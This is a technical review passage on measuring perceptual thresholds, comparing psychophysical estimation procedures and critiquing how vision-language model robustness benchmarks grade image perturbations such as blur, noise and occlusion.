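Accuracy is not always monotonic, even in ordinary human vision. People judge depth partly from disparities, the small differences between the images in their two eyes. A disparity can be too small or too large to give any sense of depth, so accuracy rises with disparity and later falls. For some people, the fall begins at as little as 480 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

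In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated this task to compare six procedures. The previous section covered four of them: the method of constant stimuli, ZEST, psi and psi-marginal. The fifth, psi-grid, is a version of psi that redraws its grid of candidate thresholds and slopes around the current estimate as answers come in. The sixth, psi-marg-grid, combines psi-marginal with a moving grid.

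Each simulated observer answered 60, 90 or 120 two-option questions, and the threshold was the disparity that gave 75% correct. The true thresholds ranged from 5 to 1,960 arcseconds, with 2,000 runs at each threshold. Each run used a newly drawn slope and a newly drawn lapse rate between 0.5% and 3.5%, while the procedures assumed a lapse rate of 1.75%. One version of each procedure assumed that accuracy only rises with disparity, and the other had an extra parameter for how steeply accuracy falls after rising.

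| True curve | Curve the procedure assumes | Median bias, as a share of the threshold | Spread of the middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rises | Only rises | under 1% (constant stimuli: over 3.5%) | under 35% (constant stimuli: over 50%) |
| Rises, then falls | Only rises | over 4,000% for all six | not interpretable |
| Rises, then falls | May fall again | under 5% for all six | under 42%, except for constant stimuli |
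| Only rises | May fall again | under 5% for all six | under 35%, except for constant stimuli |

Chopin and colleagues counted every estimate above 1,300 arcseconds as 1,300, the level beyond which they class a person as stereoblind. If every estimate had hit that cap, the average bias over their range of thresholds would have been about 4,400%. The figure of 4,000% is close to this, so the typical estimate must have been at or near the cap, even for observers with excellent depth vision.

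The adaptive procedures all began with twelve fixed trials, from 2,500 arcseconds down to 20. An observer with a low upper limit gets many of the large disparities wrong. If the assumed curve can only rise with disparity, an error at 2,500 arcseconds suggests an even higher threshold. Increasing the trials from 60 to 120 hardly helped. The method of constant stimuli samples the whole range regardless of the answers, but it failed just as badly, so the main fault is the assumed curve rather than the choice of stimulus strengths.

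The equivalent would be a VLM that fails under mild noise and recovers under stronger noise. A procedure that assumes recovery is impossible would treat the early errors as evidence of a very low threshold.

Psi-marginal and psi-marg-grid did best throughout. When the curve rose and then fell, the middle half of their estimates spanned about 25% of the true threshold after 60 trials, compared with 35% for psi-grid, the next best. ZEST and psi needed about twice as many trials to match psi-marg-grid. When the curve only rose, the two best methods did equally well at 120 trials whether or not they allowed for a fall, with bias below 0.5% and a spread of about 15%. Chopin and colleagues recommend psi-marginal when the experimenter knows roughly where the threshold lies, and psi-marg-grid otherwise.

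These results are a best case for the flexible versions, because the simulated curves had exactly the shape those versions allowed for, a single peak followed by a straight decline. The flexible versions could still give wrong estimates for a model whose accuracy goes up and down several times.

### Observers who answer at random

A VLM whose answers don't depend on the image has no visual threshold, and a procedure should not assign it one. Chopin and colleagues also simulated observers who guessed on every trial, and counted a miss whenever a procedure gave one of them a threshold below 1,300 arcseconds.

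The versions that assumed a rising curve missed at most 1.1% of these observers. The flexible versions differed widely:

| Procedure, allowing for a fall | Random observers missed |
|---|---|
| Constant stimuli | 56–63% |
| Psi and psi-grid | 21–34% |
| ZEST, psi-marginal and psi-marg-grid | about 4% at 60 trials, 1% at 90, 0.15% at 120 |

This is probably because a curve with a peak can fit a lucky run at small disparities as if it were real ability, and errors at large disparities as if they marked the upper limit. This error is the main drawback of flexibility in a short test. For psi-marginal at 60 trials, the miss rate rises from zero to about 4%. With a VLM, the experimenter can also check accuracy on clean images first. If accuracy with the clean image is no better than without any image, there is no threshold to measure.

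### Drift and dependence between trials

People learn, tire and lose concentration during a test, and one answer can influence the next. In *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann (2011) simulated observers whose behaviour changed in such ways. The confidence intervals around the fitted parameters were too narrow, and collecting more trials did not correct this.

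The usual calculation treats every answer as a separate piece of evidence. But 50 answers from an observer's bad spell are 50 measurements of that one spell, and they reveal little about how the observer does at other times. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, describe this with a beta-binomial model. The observer's chance of success at a given strength is no longer fixed at P. Each block of N trials draws its own chance from a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1, with mean P and variance η²P(1 − P). The variance of the proportion correct in a block is then

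P(1 − P)/N × (1 + (N − 1)η²)

The first part is the variance for independent answers, and the bracket is the ratio of the real variance to that value. When η is zero, the bracket is 1 and the usual calculation holds.

Suppose P is 60% and η is 0.2. For a block of 50 trials, the usual calculation gives a standard error of 6.9 percentage points, but the real figure is 11.9. For a single block of 500, the two figures are 2.2 and 10.0 points. Using ten times as many trials therefore reduces the real error only slightly, while the calculated error falls by two thirds. Ten separate blocks of 50 would reduce the real standard error to 3.8 points, because each block comes from a different spell.

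Fründ and colleagues fit the curve as if the answers were independent, measure how widely the block scores scatter around it, and widen the intervals accordingly. For instance, if the scatter has three times the expected variance, intervals about 1.7 (√3) times as wide would account for it. In their simulations, the correction worked almost regardless of the number of trials and the type of fault.

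Schütt and colleagues instead estimate η together with the threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate. When η was 0.2, their 95% intervals contained the true value in 92–97% of simulated tests. When η was 0.5, coverage for the threshold fell to around 80%, but that value is extreme, since η never exceeded 0.35 in 489 real datasets from experiments on contrast perception.

They also simulated three observers who violated the assumptions in other ways. One had a threshold that drifted slowly. Another had a lower threshold after a correct answer and a higher one after an error. The third favoured whichever of two response options had been correct last time. On average, the threshold estimates remained close to the true threshold for all three. The intervals contained the true threshold in 75–98% of tests, least often for the drifting observer. An analysis that assumed independence did even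 worse, especially in long tests.

The slope was affected more. Drift made the fitted curve up to 26% wider than the observer's momentary curve, because averaging several steep curves at different positions gives a shallow one. Wallis, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *The slope of the psychometric function and non-stationarity of thresholds in spatiotemporal contrast vision*, warn of the same problem when researchers pool sessions with different thresholds. The fitted curve for the observer who favoured the last correct option was 18–42% too wide, but the answers showed no extra scatter, so a check based on scatter would not detect this fault.

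The beta-binomial model also needs trials grouped into blocks. A single trial is either right or wrong, so it cannot show extra variance, and an adaptive run that seldom repeats a strength provides little information about that variance. Schütt and colleagues advise pooling trials at the same strength, unless performance may have changed systematically over the test, as it does when an observer learns.

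*Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* suggests another remedy, which is to add terms for past stimuli and responses to the model. It also points out that an observer might adapt to the stimuli that an adaptive procedure chooses. Checks for dependence between trials have been rare even in research on people. Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014) found that only one of 54 relevant articles in the *Journal of Vision* tested and corrected for it.

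### A wrong lapse rate

Drift mostly distorts the error bars and the slope, whereas assuming the wrong lapse rate can also shift the estimated threshold. For example, models A and B from the first section both have a midpoint of 40 and a scale of 8, but A gets 5% of clean questions wrong and B gets 30% wrong. Suppose an analyst tests both at strengths 24 and 40, with enough trials to make sampling error negligible, and assumes a lapse rate of zero.

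Model B scores 64.6% at strength 24 and 47.5% at 40. With g = 0.25 and l = 0, the analyst calculates F as (P − 0.25)/0.75, which gives 0.53 and 0.30. The true values are 0.88 and 0.50. Fitting the logistic curve to the wrong values, and doing the same for A, gives:

| | True value for both | Fitted for A | Fitted for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint a | 40 | 38.7 | 25.9 |
| Scale s | 8 | 9.6 | 16.6 |

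Two models with equally robust vision now appear to be 13 units apart. More trials would only make the analyst more confident in this false difference.

Wichmann and Hill found the same pattern in simulations of human observers with lapse rates of up to 5%. They placed trials at six strengths, in seven arrangements. Fixing the lapse rate at zero lowered the estimated slope by up to 30% and shifted the threshold by up to about 8% of the stimulus range. With 960 trials, the 95% interval often excluded the true value. Thresholds were biased even when no trial was easy enough for 80% accuracy, so avoiding easy stimuli did not remove the bias.

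Fixing the lapse rate at a small positive number worked only when that number was within about one percentage point of the true rate. Letting the lapse rate vary within a narrow range removed most of the bias, even though the lapse rate estimates were poor. Chopin and colleagues kept the lapse rate fixed and acknowledge that this probably added to the bias of the method of constant stimuli. Treutwein and Strasburger (1999), in *Fitting the psychometric function*, consider wrong fixed values a particular problem when a procedure estimates only the threshold, as QUEST and ZEST do. For a VLM, accuracy on clean images can set the range for the lapse rate.

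### Readiness to say "yes"

If every picture in a test contains a dog, a VLM that always says "yes" when asked whether there is one will be right at every noise level and will seem completely robust. A milder bias toward "yes" or "no" shifts the threshold less.

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell whether a target is present, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer needs before saying "yes". A simple count of correct detections combines the two. To separate them, the experimenter needs trials without a target, which show how often the observer says "yes" when no target is present (the false-alarm rate).

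In *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026) tested four procedures for estimating thresholds on 69 people, who looked for faint grey circles on a checkerboard shown for 50 milliseconds. Each person completed 200 trials with each procedure. Two of the procedures, a classic staircase and the classic method of constant stimuli, use only the hit rate, which is the share of targets detected. The other two were versions of these in which half of the trials had no target. Each person then took a 100-trial test at each of the four estimated contrasts, again with no target in half of the trials. The aim was 70% accuracy.

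| Procedure | Estimated threshold (screen contrast units) | Accuracy in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Classic staircase | 44 | 84% |
| Classic constant stimuli | 40 | 85% |
| Staircase with target-absent trials | 33 | 71% |
| Constant stimuli with target-absent trials | 39 | 84% |

The new staircase works in blocks of ten trials, five with a target and five blank. After each block, it averages the hit rate and the percentage of blanks correctly rejected. The next block has a lower contrast if this average is above 70% and a higher contrast if it is below. The contrast changes by 1 unit when the average is close to 70% and by 4 units when it is far away. Someone who always says "yes" scores 100% on the targets and 0% on the blanks, which averages to 50%, so the contrast increases.

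Part of the gap between the two staircases comes from their different targets. The classic staircase targets a hit rate of about 70%. The participants were cautious, with false-alarm rates of 8–12%, and 70% hits with 10% false alarms gives an average accuracy of 80%. The classic staircase would therefore have ended at an easier contrast than the other even if it had worked perfectly, which accounts for a good deal of the "overestimate".

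The stronger objection to the classic procedures is that their thresholds depend on the criterion. The study's supplement, *Validation at 90% Target Accuracy*, simulates observers who all have 70% average accuracy at a contrast of 33 but differ in their false-alarm rates:

| False-alarm rate | Classic staircase | Staircase with target-absent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1 | 32.6 |
| 20% | 36.5 | 32.9 |
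| 35% | 31.6 | 33.0 |

The classic staircase makes cautious observers appear to have the worst vision and eager ones the best. A perturbation test would likewise make a VLM that readily says "yes" seem more robust than a cautious one.

The simulation defines equal ability as equal average accuracy, which is what the new staircase measures, so the staircase was bound to do well. The groups still differ in d′, the standard measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory. This measure is the distance between the "present" and "absent" distributions of evidence, in standard deviations, and it is about 1.5 for the most cautious group and 1.1 for the other two. Average accuracy therefore removes much but not all of the influence of the criterion.

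Adding target-absent trials is not enough if the analysis uses them poorly. In the modified method of constant stimuli, the fit treated blank trials as another contrast level and still set the threshold at 70% "yes" answers. Raising the share of blanks to 60% left test accuracy at 78%. An analyst could instead set the threshold at the contrast where the hit rate is 40 points above the false-alarm rate, which is equivalent to 70% average accuracy.

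Another option is forced choice, in which the experimenter shows two pictures and asks which one contains the dog. The model then cannot score well by always answering "yes". It may still choose the first picture too often, so the dog should appear equally often in each position.

### Faults and remedies

| Fault in the observer or the analysis | Effect on the estimate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy changes direction | Threshold can land at the far end of the scale | Psi-marginal with a curve that may change direction, ideally with 120 trials |
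| Random answers | Some flexible procedures report a normal threshold | Psi-marginal or ZEST with 120 trials, and a check on clean images |
| Drift or dependence between trials | Intervals too narrow, and often too shallow a slope | Several separate blocks, with wider intervals or a beta-binomial fit |
| Wrong fixed lapse rate | Biased threshold and slope | Measure clean accuracy and let the lapse rate vary around it |
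| Preference for "yes" or "no" | Threshold moves with the preference | Target-absent trials that count towards accuracy, or forced choice |

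## Benchmarks with fixed severity levels

Robustness benchmarks for VLMs usually apply each perturbation at a few severity levels chosen in advance. This is the method of constant stimuli with very few levels, and it seldom gives an exact threshold. If a model meets the chosen standard at one level and misses it at the next, its threshold lies between the two, provided accuracy only falls as the perturbation gets more severe. If the model meets the standard at every level, its threshold lies beyond the most severe one.

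### Bracketing a threshold

VLM-RobustBench, the 2026 benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, has seven on/off perturbations, such as turning the picture upside down or inverting its colours, in addition to the 42 graded ones described earlier. With three strengths for each graded type, the 49 types make 133 settings. The eleven models tested date from 2025 and early 2026, have between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and belong to four open-weight families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. Nine answer directly, and the main results are averages over these nine. The other two are "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which reason at length before they answer. At each setting, each model answered 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

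The table gives the accuracy lost on MMBench, in percentage points, averaged over three Qwen models and three InternVL models.

| Perturbation | Low, middle and high settings | Loss, Qwen3-VL | Loss, InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlargement factor) | 1.5, 3, 6 | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |
| Elastic warping (displacement strength) | 30, 80, 180 | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
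| Pixelation (scale, lower is coarser) | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 6.1 | 0.6, 1.6, 13.0 |
| JPEG compression (quality) | 80, 50, 20 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |

If failure means a loss of ten points, both families fail between upsampling factors of 1.5 and 3, so the sweep cannot rank them. Linear interpolation would put Qwen's threshold at about 2.6 and InternVL's at about 2.2, but the real curve may not be linear. Pixelation does separate them, because InternVL fails between 0.5 and 0.2 while Qwen still passes at 0.2. For JPEG compression, the sweep shows only that both families pass at quality 20.

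Upsampling enlarges an image by filling in new pixels through interpolation. Saxena and colleagues suspect that it does so much harm because it disturbs the small square patches into which a vision encoder divides an image, but they did not test that explanation.

The seven on-or-off perturbations have no adjustable strength, so they have no threshold. Some of them may also change the right answer. Mirroring a picture moves a cup from the left side to the right, for example, but the benchmark keeps the same questions and answer key. Mirroring lowered scores on MMBench by 6.9 points, and part of that drop may come from answers that were correct for the mirrored picture but were marked wrong.

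### What "low" and "high" mean

Glass blur scrambles neighbouring pixels and smooths the result, as frosted glass does. At its low setting, it reduced the nine models' average score on MMBench by 8.1 points. Cutting brightness to a tenth, the high setting for darkening, reduced the average by only 1.6 points. Saxena and colleagues call this a severity paradox.

One table in the paper lists a 4.0-point loss for the Qwen family under the same darkening, which is hard to reconcile with only about 3% of those models' answers going from right to wrong. Even a 4.0-point loss is well below the 7.0 points that Qwen lost to low glass blur, so the comparison still holds.

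The three strengths of each perturbation are ordered by how damaged the picture looks, so severity labels are not comparable across perturbation types. This makes the result less paradoxical than it sounds. Comparing blur with darkening cannot show whether accuracy can rise as a single perturbation gets stronger.

At the benchmark's fixed severity levels, the models cope well with large changes in brightness or compression and badly with small disturbances to local shape. The benchmark has no human scores on the same questions and images, so it can't show whether this weakness is peculiar to VLMs.

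Even within one type of perturbation, a severity level may not correspond to a single physical quantity. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-level elastic warp with three settings that change together. Between levels 2 and 3, the displacement setting falls from 448 to 11, while the smoothing width falls from about 18 pixels to 2. The picture may well look worse at level 3, but if a model starts to fail between those levels, there is no obvious halfway strength to test next.

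One remedy is to set the levels by performance, as Li and colleagues did in LAION-C (2025). The benchmark has six distortions with five levels each. One distortion, Mosaic, rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each showing a different image of similar colour. Li and colleagues tuned the hardest level of each distortion until either people or ViT-B, a standard image-recognition network, did no better than chance, which is about 6% with 16 categories.

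Differences between models are easier to see when the severity levels take accuracy from near-perfect to chance. Across nine models trained on web images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on older tests of unfamiliar images. The levels do not match perfectly across distortions, since level 5 may be impossible for people under one distortion and for the network under another.

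Human data give such a scale a reference point. Nineteen students classified LAION-C images in a dark laboratory, viewing each for 2.5 seconds, and completed 11,400 trials. If those trials were spread evenly over the 30 combinations of distortion and level, each combination had 380, enough to estimate accuracy with a standard error of at most 2.6 percentage points. The best models matched or beat the best people, but this finding rests mainly on the 58 image classifiers in the main group. The two general-purpose VLMs, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were 2024 models and were tested on only a subset of the images.

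### Accuracy that rises with severity

Saxena and colleagues tested whether accuracy always falls further as severity increases. For each pair of a model and a graded perturbation, they looked for reversals, where a milder level reduced accuracy more than the next harsher one. They found at least one reversal in 30% of pairs on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation between severity and accuracy loss, which would be 1 if loss always increased with severity, averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

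These rates probably overstate how often damage really helps. A reversal counts even if it comes from a single question, which is worth 0.12 points on MMBench. A perturbation with no effect would put the three severity levels in random order, and five of the six possible orders contain a reversal. Many perturbations have almost no effect. On MMBench, 304 of the 378 low-severity results were within a point of the clean score or above it.

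Some of the reversals could be sampling error, because another sample of questions could put two close levels in the opposite order. Saxena and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that the models and the perturbations give the same output every time. That holds only for these particular questions, whereas a threshold is meant to describe how a model handles questions of this kind in general. At low severity, about 3% of MMBench answers changed between right and wrong. If a similar share changes between neighbouring levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points on MMBench and 0.9 on MMMU-Pro. Reversals of less than a point are therefore weak evidence, and the published rates do not separate them from large ones.

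Glass blur is a much stronger case. Its loss on MMBench shrinks at every step in these three families:

| Family | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

Gemma fails at the low setting and passes at the other two under the ten-point rule, so it has no single threshold on this scale. A search that starts at the high setting and tests only harsher ones would miss the failure.

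The glass blur scale may be at fault. The only setting listed for glass blur is the width of the smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the pixels are scrambled equally at all three levels, wider smoothing may hide some of the scrambling, making the "high" image easier for a model to read. If the scrambling increased while the smoothing stayed fixed, performance might fall as severity rises.

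*BRUCE* also reports accuracy that recovers as damage increases. It tests seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on four levels each of blur, contrast loss, rotation and cropping. A further test crops the picture progressively from each of its four sides. Several models did better at a middle crop than at a lighter one, and the paper suggests that the middle crop had removed something distracting.

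That could be right, but some of the samples are small. On its hardest chemistry set, every clean score is a multiple of 1/46, which suggests 46 questions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 13.0% on clean images and averaged 17.8% on perturbed ones, a gain of about two correct answers if the set has 46 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on clean images and 13.6% on cropped ones. The authors reproduced the clean result but could not explain it. A problem with the answer format seems more likely to me than a benefit from cropping.

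### Thresholds beyond the tested range

A sweep can also stop before the model fails. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, ran such a test in September 2026 on ten commercially hosted models. The questions concern geometry and simple physics, such as whether a stack of blocks will tip over. The researchers added Gaussian noise to 680 generated images, each with five questions. The noise has the same pattern at every level and differs only in strength. Six of the ten models show the range of results:

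| Model | Clean | Noise 15 | Noise 25 | Noise 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.7% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 39.1% |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 36.8% | 35.7% | 34.4% |

The noise levels are standard deviations on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The strongest, 40, is about 0.16 on the 0 to 1 scale. For comparison, VLM-RobustBench uses 0.10 for Gaussian noise at its high setting, and Xu and colleagues use 0.38 at their fifth level.

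None of the ten models lost ten points, so by that rule all ten thresholds are above 40. Statisticians call such a result censored because it gives a lower limit but no upper one. Recording the thresholds as 40 would be wrong, and the sweep cannot show which model would fail first under stronger noise.

Extrapolating the curve does not help much. If we assume that Claude Opus 5's accuracy would eventually fall to 34.2%, the score for always giving the most common answer, logistic curves with midpoints at 65 and 78 both pass within two points of all four of its scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores hardly change, so they put almost no upper limit on the midpoint.

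The choice of criterion matters for the weakest models. Inkling's clean score is only 4.5 points above that same 34.2%, and at noise 40 it has lost nearly all of that margin. Claude Opus 5 has lost more points, but only 22% of its margin. By the midpoint rule, Inkling fails between noise 15 and 25, although a 4.5-point margin is too small to place a midpoint reliably.

Jawaid and colleagues deliberately kept the range narrow because they wanted to know whether illegible pictures could explain the models' mistakes. They checked examples by eye and would have dropped any noise level at which a person could no longer find the answer, but they did not need to drop any. The sweep answers their question well, though they warn against treating the small differences as a precise measure of robustness.

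VLM-RobustBench has the same limitation under the midpoint rule. Averaged over the nine models, only two of its 42 graded perturbations, upsampling at a factor of 6 and the strongest elastic warp, removed more than half of the visual gain on MMBench. For the other 40, the midpoint lies outside the tested range or does not exist.

A flat curve can also mean that a model hardly uses the image. In *BRUCE*, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B scored 39.36% on clean images from an easier chemistry set and averaged the same on perturbed ones. On a mathematics set, both figures were 32.41%. A model that gave the same answers regardless of the image would produce this pattern. Testing LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B without images would show whether its scores depend on them.

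### Occlusion, cropping and object size

In most of these benchmarks, the model answers one question about one picture. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models can operate simulated appliances such as microwaves and coffee machines. The model receives a picture of the device, chooses a point to press, turn or pull, and then receives the result. It can also switch to another view. The table gives the share of tasks that two 2025 models completed, out of a random tenth of the benchmark's 14,953.

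| Perturbation | Gemini 3 Flash | Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Vision-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 16.3% |
| Blur, width 1 | 51.9% | 14.7% |
| Blur, width 3 | 40.9% | 10.3% |
| Blur, width 5 | 38.5% | 10.2% |
| Occlusion, 10% | 50.1% | 15.9% |
| Occlusion, 25% | 50.7% | 17.2% |
| Occlusion, 40% | 47.1% | 14.6% |

By the ten-point rule, Gemini's blur threshold lies between widths 1 and 3. Doubao never fails by that rule, but only because its clean score is so low. At width 5, Doubao had lost 38% of its clean score and Gemini 30%, so neither had lost half.

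For both models, most of the drop occurs between widths 1 and 3, and the curve then flattens well above zero. This may be because some tasks depend on small symbols that a moderate blur wipes out, while others need only a large handle or door that stays visible. A single S-shaped curve that falls to zero would fit such a mixture poorly.

Occlusion did less harm. The two models scored 0.6 and 1.3 points higher with 25% of the picture covered than with 10%, but these gains are within sampling error for about 1,500 tasks. Random patches often miss the control needed for the task, and a model that cannot see a button in one view may find it in another.

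These occlusion figures are hard to compare with other studies, because each study hides the picture in its own way:

| Study | How it hides part of the picture | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | eight black patches at random positions | 10%, 25% and 40% of the area |
| Saxena and colleagues | random block | 5%, 15% and 25% of the area |
| Saxena and colleagues | block over the centre | ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 |
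| Saxena and colleagues | grid of masks | ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 |
| *BRUCE* | centre crop, which removes the edges | ratios of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Li and colleagues | stickers or geometric shapes on top | five levels set by difficulty |

The harm from occlusion depends on the shape and position of the covered region as well as its area. One block covering a quarter of the image can hide a whole object, while scattered patches with the same total area may leave every object recognisable. Covering the centre of a photograph is more likely to hide its subject than cropping the edges. Reports of an occlusion threshold should therefore give all three.

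Cropping can also reverse how models rank under other perturbations. On *BRUCE*'s easier chemistry set, InternVL2.5-8B and GPT-4.1 both scored 85.1% on clean images. Under the four main perturbations, InternVL averaged 84.0% and GPT-4.1 80.3%. When the crop advanced from one side, InternVL's average fell to 42.8%, while GPT-4.1's fell only to 70.0%. These averages combine all the levels, so they do not show at which level either model's accuracy began to fall.

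Object size can also be a graded variable. V2R-Bench (2025) varies it along with the object's position, orientation and surroundings. A size threshold is like the smallest line a person can read on an eye chart, and its natural unit is the number of pixels the object covers. The experimenter should count those pixels after the model has resized the image, since that is the detail the model receives. VLM-RobustBench includes a related test, which shrinks the whole image. The strongest reduction, to a scale of 0.15, lowered Qwen3-VL's score on MMBench by 4.9 points and InternVL3.5's by 9.7.

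### Higher accuracy and larger losses

A method that improves a model's answers can also make them more sensitive to image damage. Xu and colleagues studied visual chain-of-thought, in which a model first picks out the image region that matters for the question, then answers using both a crop of that region and the full image. They tested two older 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 (2023) and VisCoT (2024), with and without this step. They applied eight ordinary kinds of damage and four adversarial attacks (small changes computed to mislead the model), each at five severity levels.

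The models lost an average of 26.3% of their clean accuracy with the extra step and 18.6% without it. They were still more accurate on the damaged images with the step in 79 of 96 comparisons. On TextCaps, a set of pictures containing text, the step raised LLaVA's clean accuracy from 52.0% to 61.6%. Gaussian noise removed nearly all of this advantage, leaving accuracy at 50.5% with the step and 50.0% without it.

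Only the version with the extra step fails here under a rule that allows a loss of one tenth of clean accuracy, while both versions pass a fixed standard of 50% accuracy. Someone choosing between them for noisy images would have little reason to prefer the one that looks more robust under the first rule.

Xu and colleagues trace the larger losses to the model's choice of crop. When image damage made the model choose a worse region, its final accuracy fell further. Adding a separate object detector to suggest more regions raised accuracy by about 6% on average.

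The individual figures should be read with caution. Every score on the bird photographs is an even whole number, which suggests that the test had only 50 questions. If so, LLaVA's apparent gain under noise, from 58% to 64%, is a difference of three answers. On scanned receipts, LLaVA's clean accuracy without the extra step was 9%, so a change of one percentage point counts as an 11% loss or gain. Three of the published loss rates for the bird photographs have the wrong sign, since accuracy rose in those cases. Correcting them would lower the average loss measured without the extra step and slightly widen the gap between the methods.

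Reasoning in words can have a similar effect. In Saxena and colleagues' tests on MMMU-Pro, none of the 133 settings lowered the accuracy of the 4B or 8B Qwen3-VL model by more than ten points when it answered directly. For the thinking versions of the same sizes, 13% of settings did. But thinking also raised clean accuracy from 31.5% to 43.5% for the smaller model and from 35.2% to 50.0% for the larger one, so their accuracy had further to fall. The published visual-gain figures cover only the models that answer directly, so it is unclear whether thinking moved the midpoint.

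## Experiments that degrade the same image step by step

A benchmark score measures how many answers are right at each severity level, but not whether the same questions stay right from one level to the next. Checking that requires recording the answer to each question at every level as its image is degraded. This matters when searching for a single image's breaking point, because the search relies on an answer staying wrong once it fails.

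### Two models with the same curve

Suppose two invented models each answer one question about each of four images, at eight blur strengths. A tick marks a right answer.

| Image | Steady model | First error | Unsteady model | First error | Bisection reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | ✓✓✗✗✗✗✗✗ | 3 | ✓✓✗✓✗✓✗✗ | 3 | 7 |
| Q | ✓✓✓✓✗✗✗✗ | 5 | ✓✓✓✗✓✗✗✗ | 4 | 4 |
| R | ✓✓✓✓✓✓✗✗ | 7 | ✓✓✓✓✗✓✓✗ | 5 | 8 |
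| S | ✓✓✓✓✓✓✓✗ | 8 | ✓✓✓✓✓✗✗✗ | 6 | 6 |

At the eight strengths, each model gets 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 images right. The average curves are therefore identical and never rise.

Bisection finds the steady model's first error on every image, at an average strength of 5.75. On image P, the unsteady model is right at strengths 4 and 6 and wrong at 7, so the search returns 7 and misses the errors at 3 and 5. Over the four images, the unsteady model's first error comes at 4.5 on average, but bisection gives 6.25 and therefore ranks the unsteady model as more robust than the steady one.

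A staircase that draws a new image for each trial avoids this problem. It only requires average accuracy to fall as the perturbation gets stronger, and it does for both models.

### Answers that change and return

Real models behave like the unsteady one on some questions. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three open models on 42,078 questions from twelve benchmarks. They showed each image at eight levels of Gaussian blur, with kernels 1, 3, 5, 7, 11, 15, 31 and 61 pixels wide. A kernel of 1 leaves the image unchanged, and a kernel of 61 removes the outlines of objects. They switched off random sampling, so an answer could change only because the image had changed.

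They measured both single-level agreement, where the answer at one blur level matches the clean-image answer, and consecutive agreement, where the answer has matched at every level so far. On a question about the position of some yellow drinks, for example, one model answered A, A, A, C, C, A, C, A as the blur increased. Its answer at the strongest blur matches the original, but the unbroken run of matches ended at a width of 7. An experimenter who tried the strongest blur first would wrongly conclude that blur never changes this answer.

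| Model | Same answer at the strongest blur | Same answer at every level | Changed and came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.2% | 32.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 28.7% | 16.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 57.6% | 48.1% | 9.5% |

The last column understates how often answers reverse, because it leaves out those that came back partway and then changed again.

Guessing without using the image could account for many of the cases in which a model changes its answer and later returns to the original. About 68% of the 3B model's answers changed at some point, and a quarter of those matched the original at the end. Random choice among four options would produce the same share. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks mix two-option, four-option and other formats.

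Net accuracy doesn't show how many answers a perturbation changes, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Saxena and colleagues counted the answers that each perturbation broke (right to wrong) and fixed (wrong to right). For graded perturbations on MMMU-Pro, they found only 1.2 to 1.6 broken answers for every fixed one. At a ratio of 1.5, a one-point drop in accuracy means that 3% of answers were broken and 2% were fixed.

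Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test from questions on which models change their answers when the image is degraded. They began with 4,000 questions, three small VLMs and 19 perturbations at five strengths. On 1,750 of the questions, each of the three models gave more than one answer across the strengths of at least one perturbation. This criterion is easy to meet, because a change under any one of the 19 perturbations is enough. The selection score also ignores the order of the answers, so A, A, A, C, C counts the same as A, C, A, C, A.

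The final test has 849 questions, and a separate analysis classifies changes as temporary or persistent. Across 13 VLMs, mild damage sometimes raised accuracy while lowering the probability the models gave to answers they still got right. Sui and colleagues chose the questions for their instability, so answers probably flip more often on this test than they would on unselected questions.

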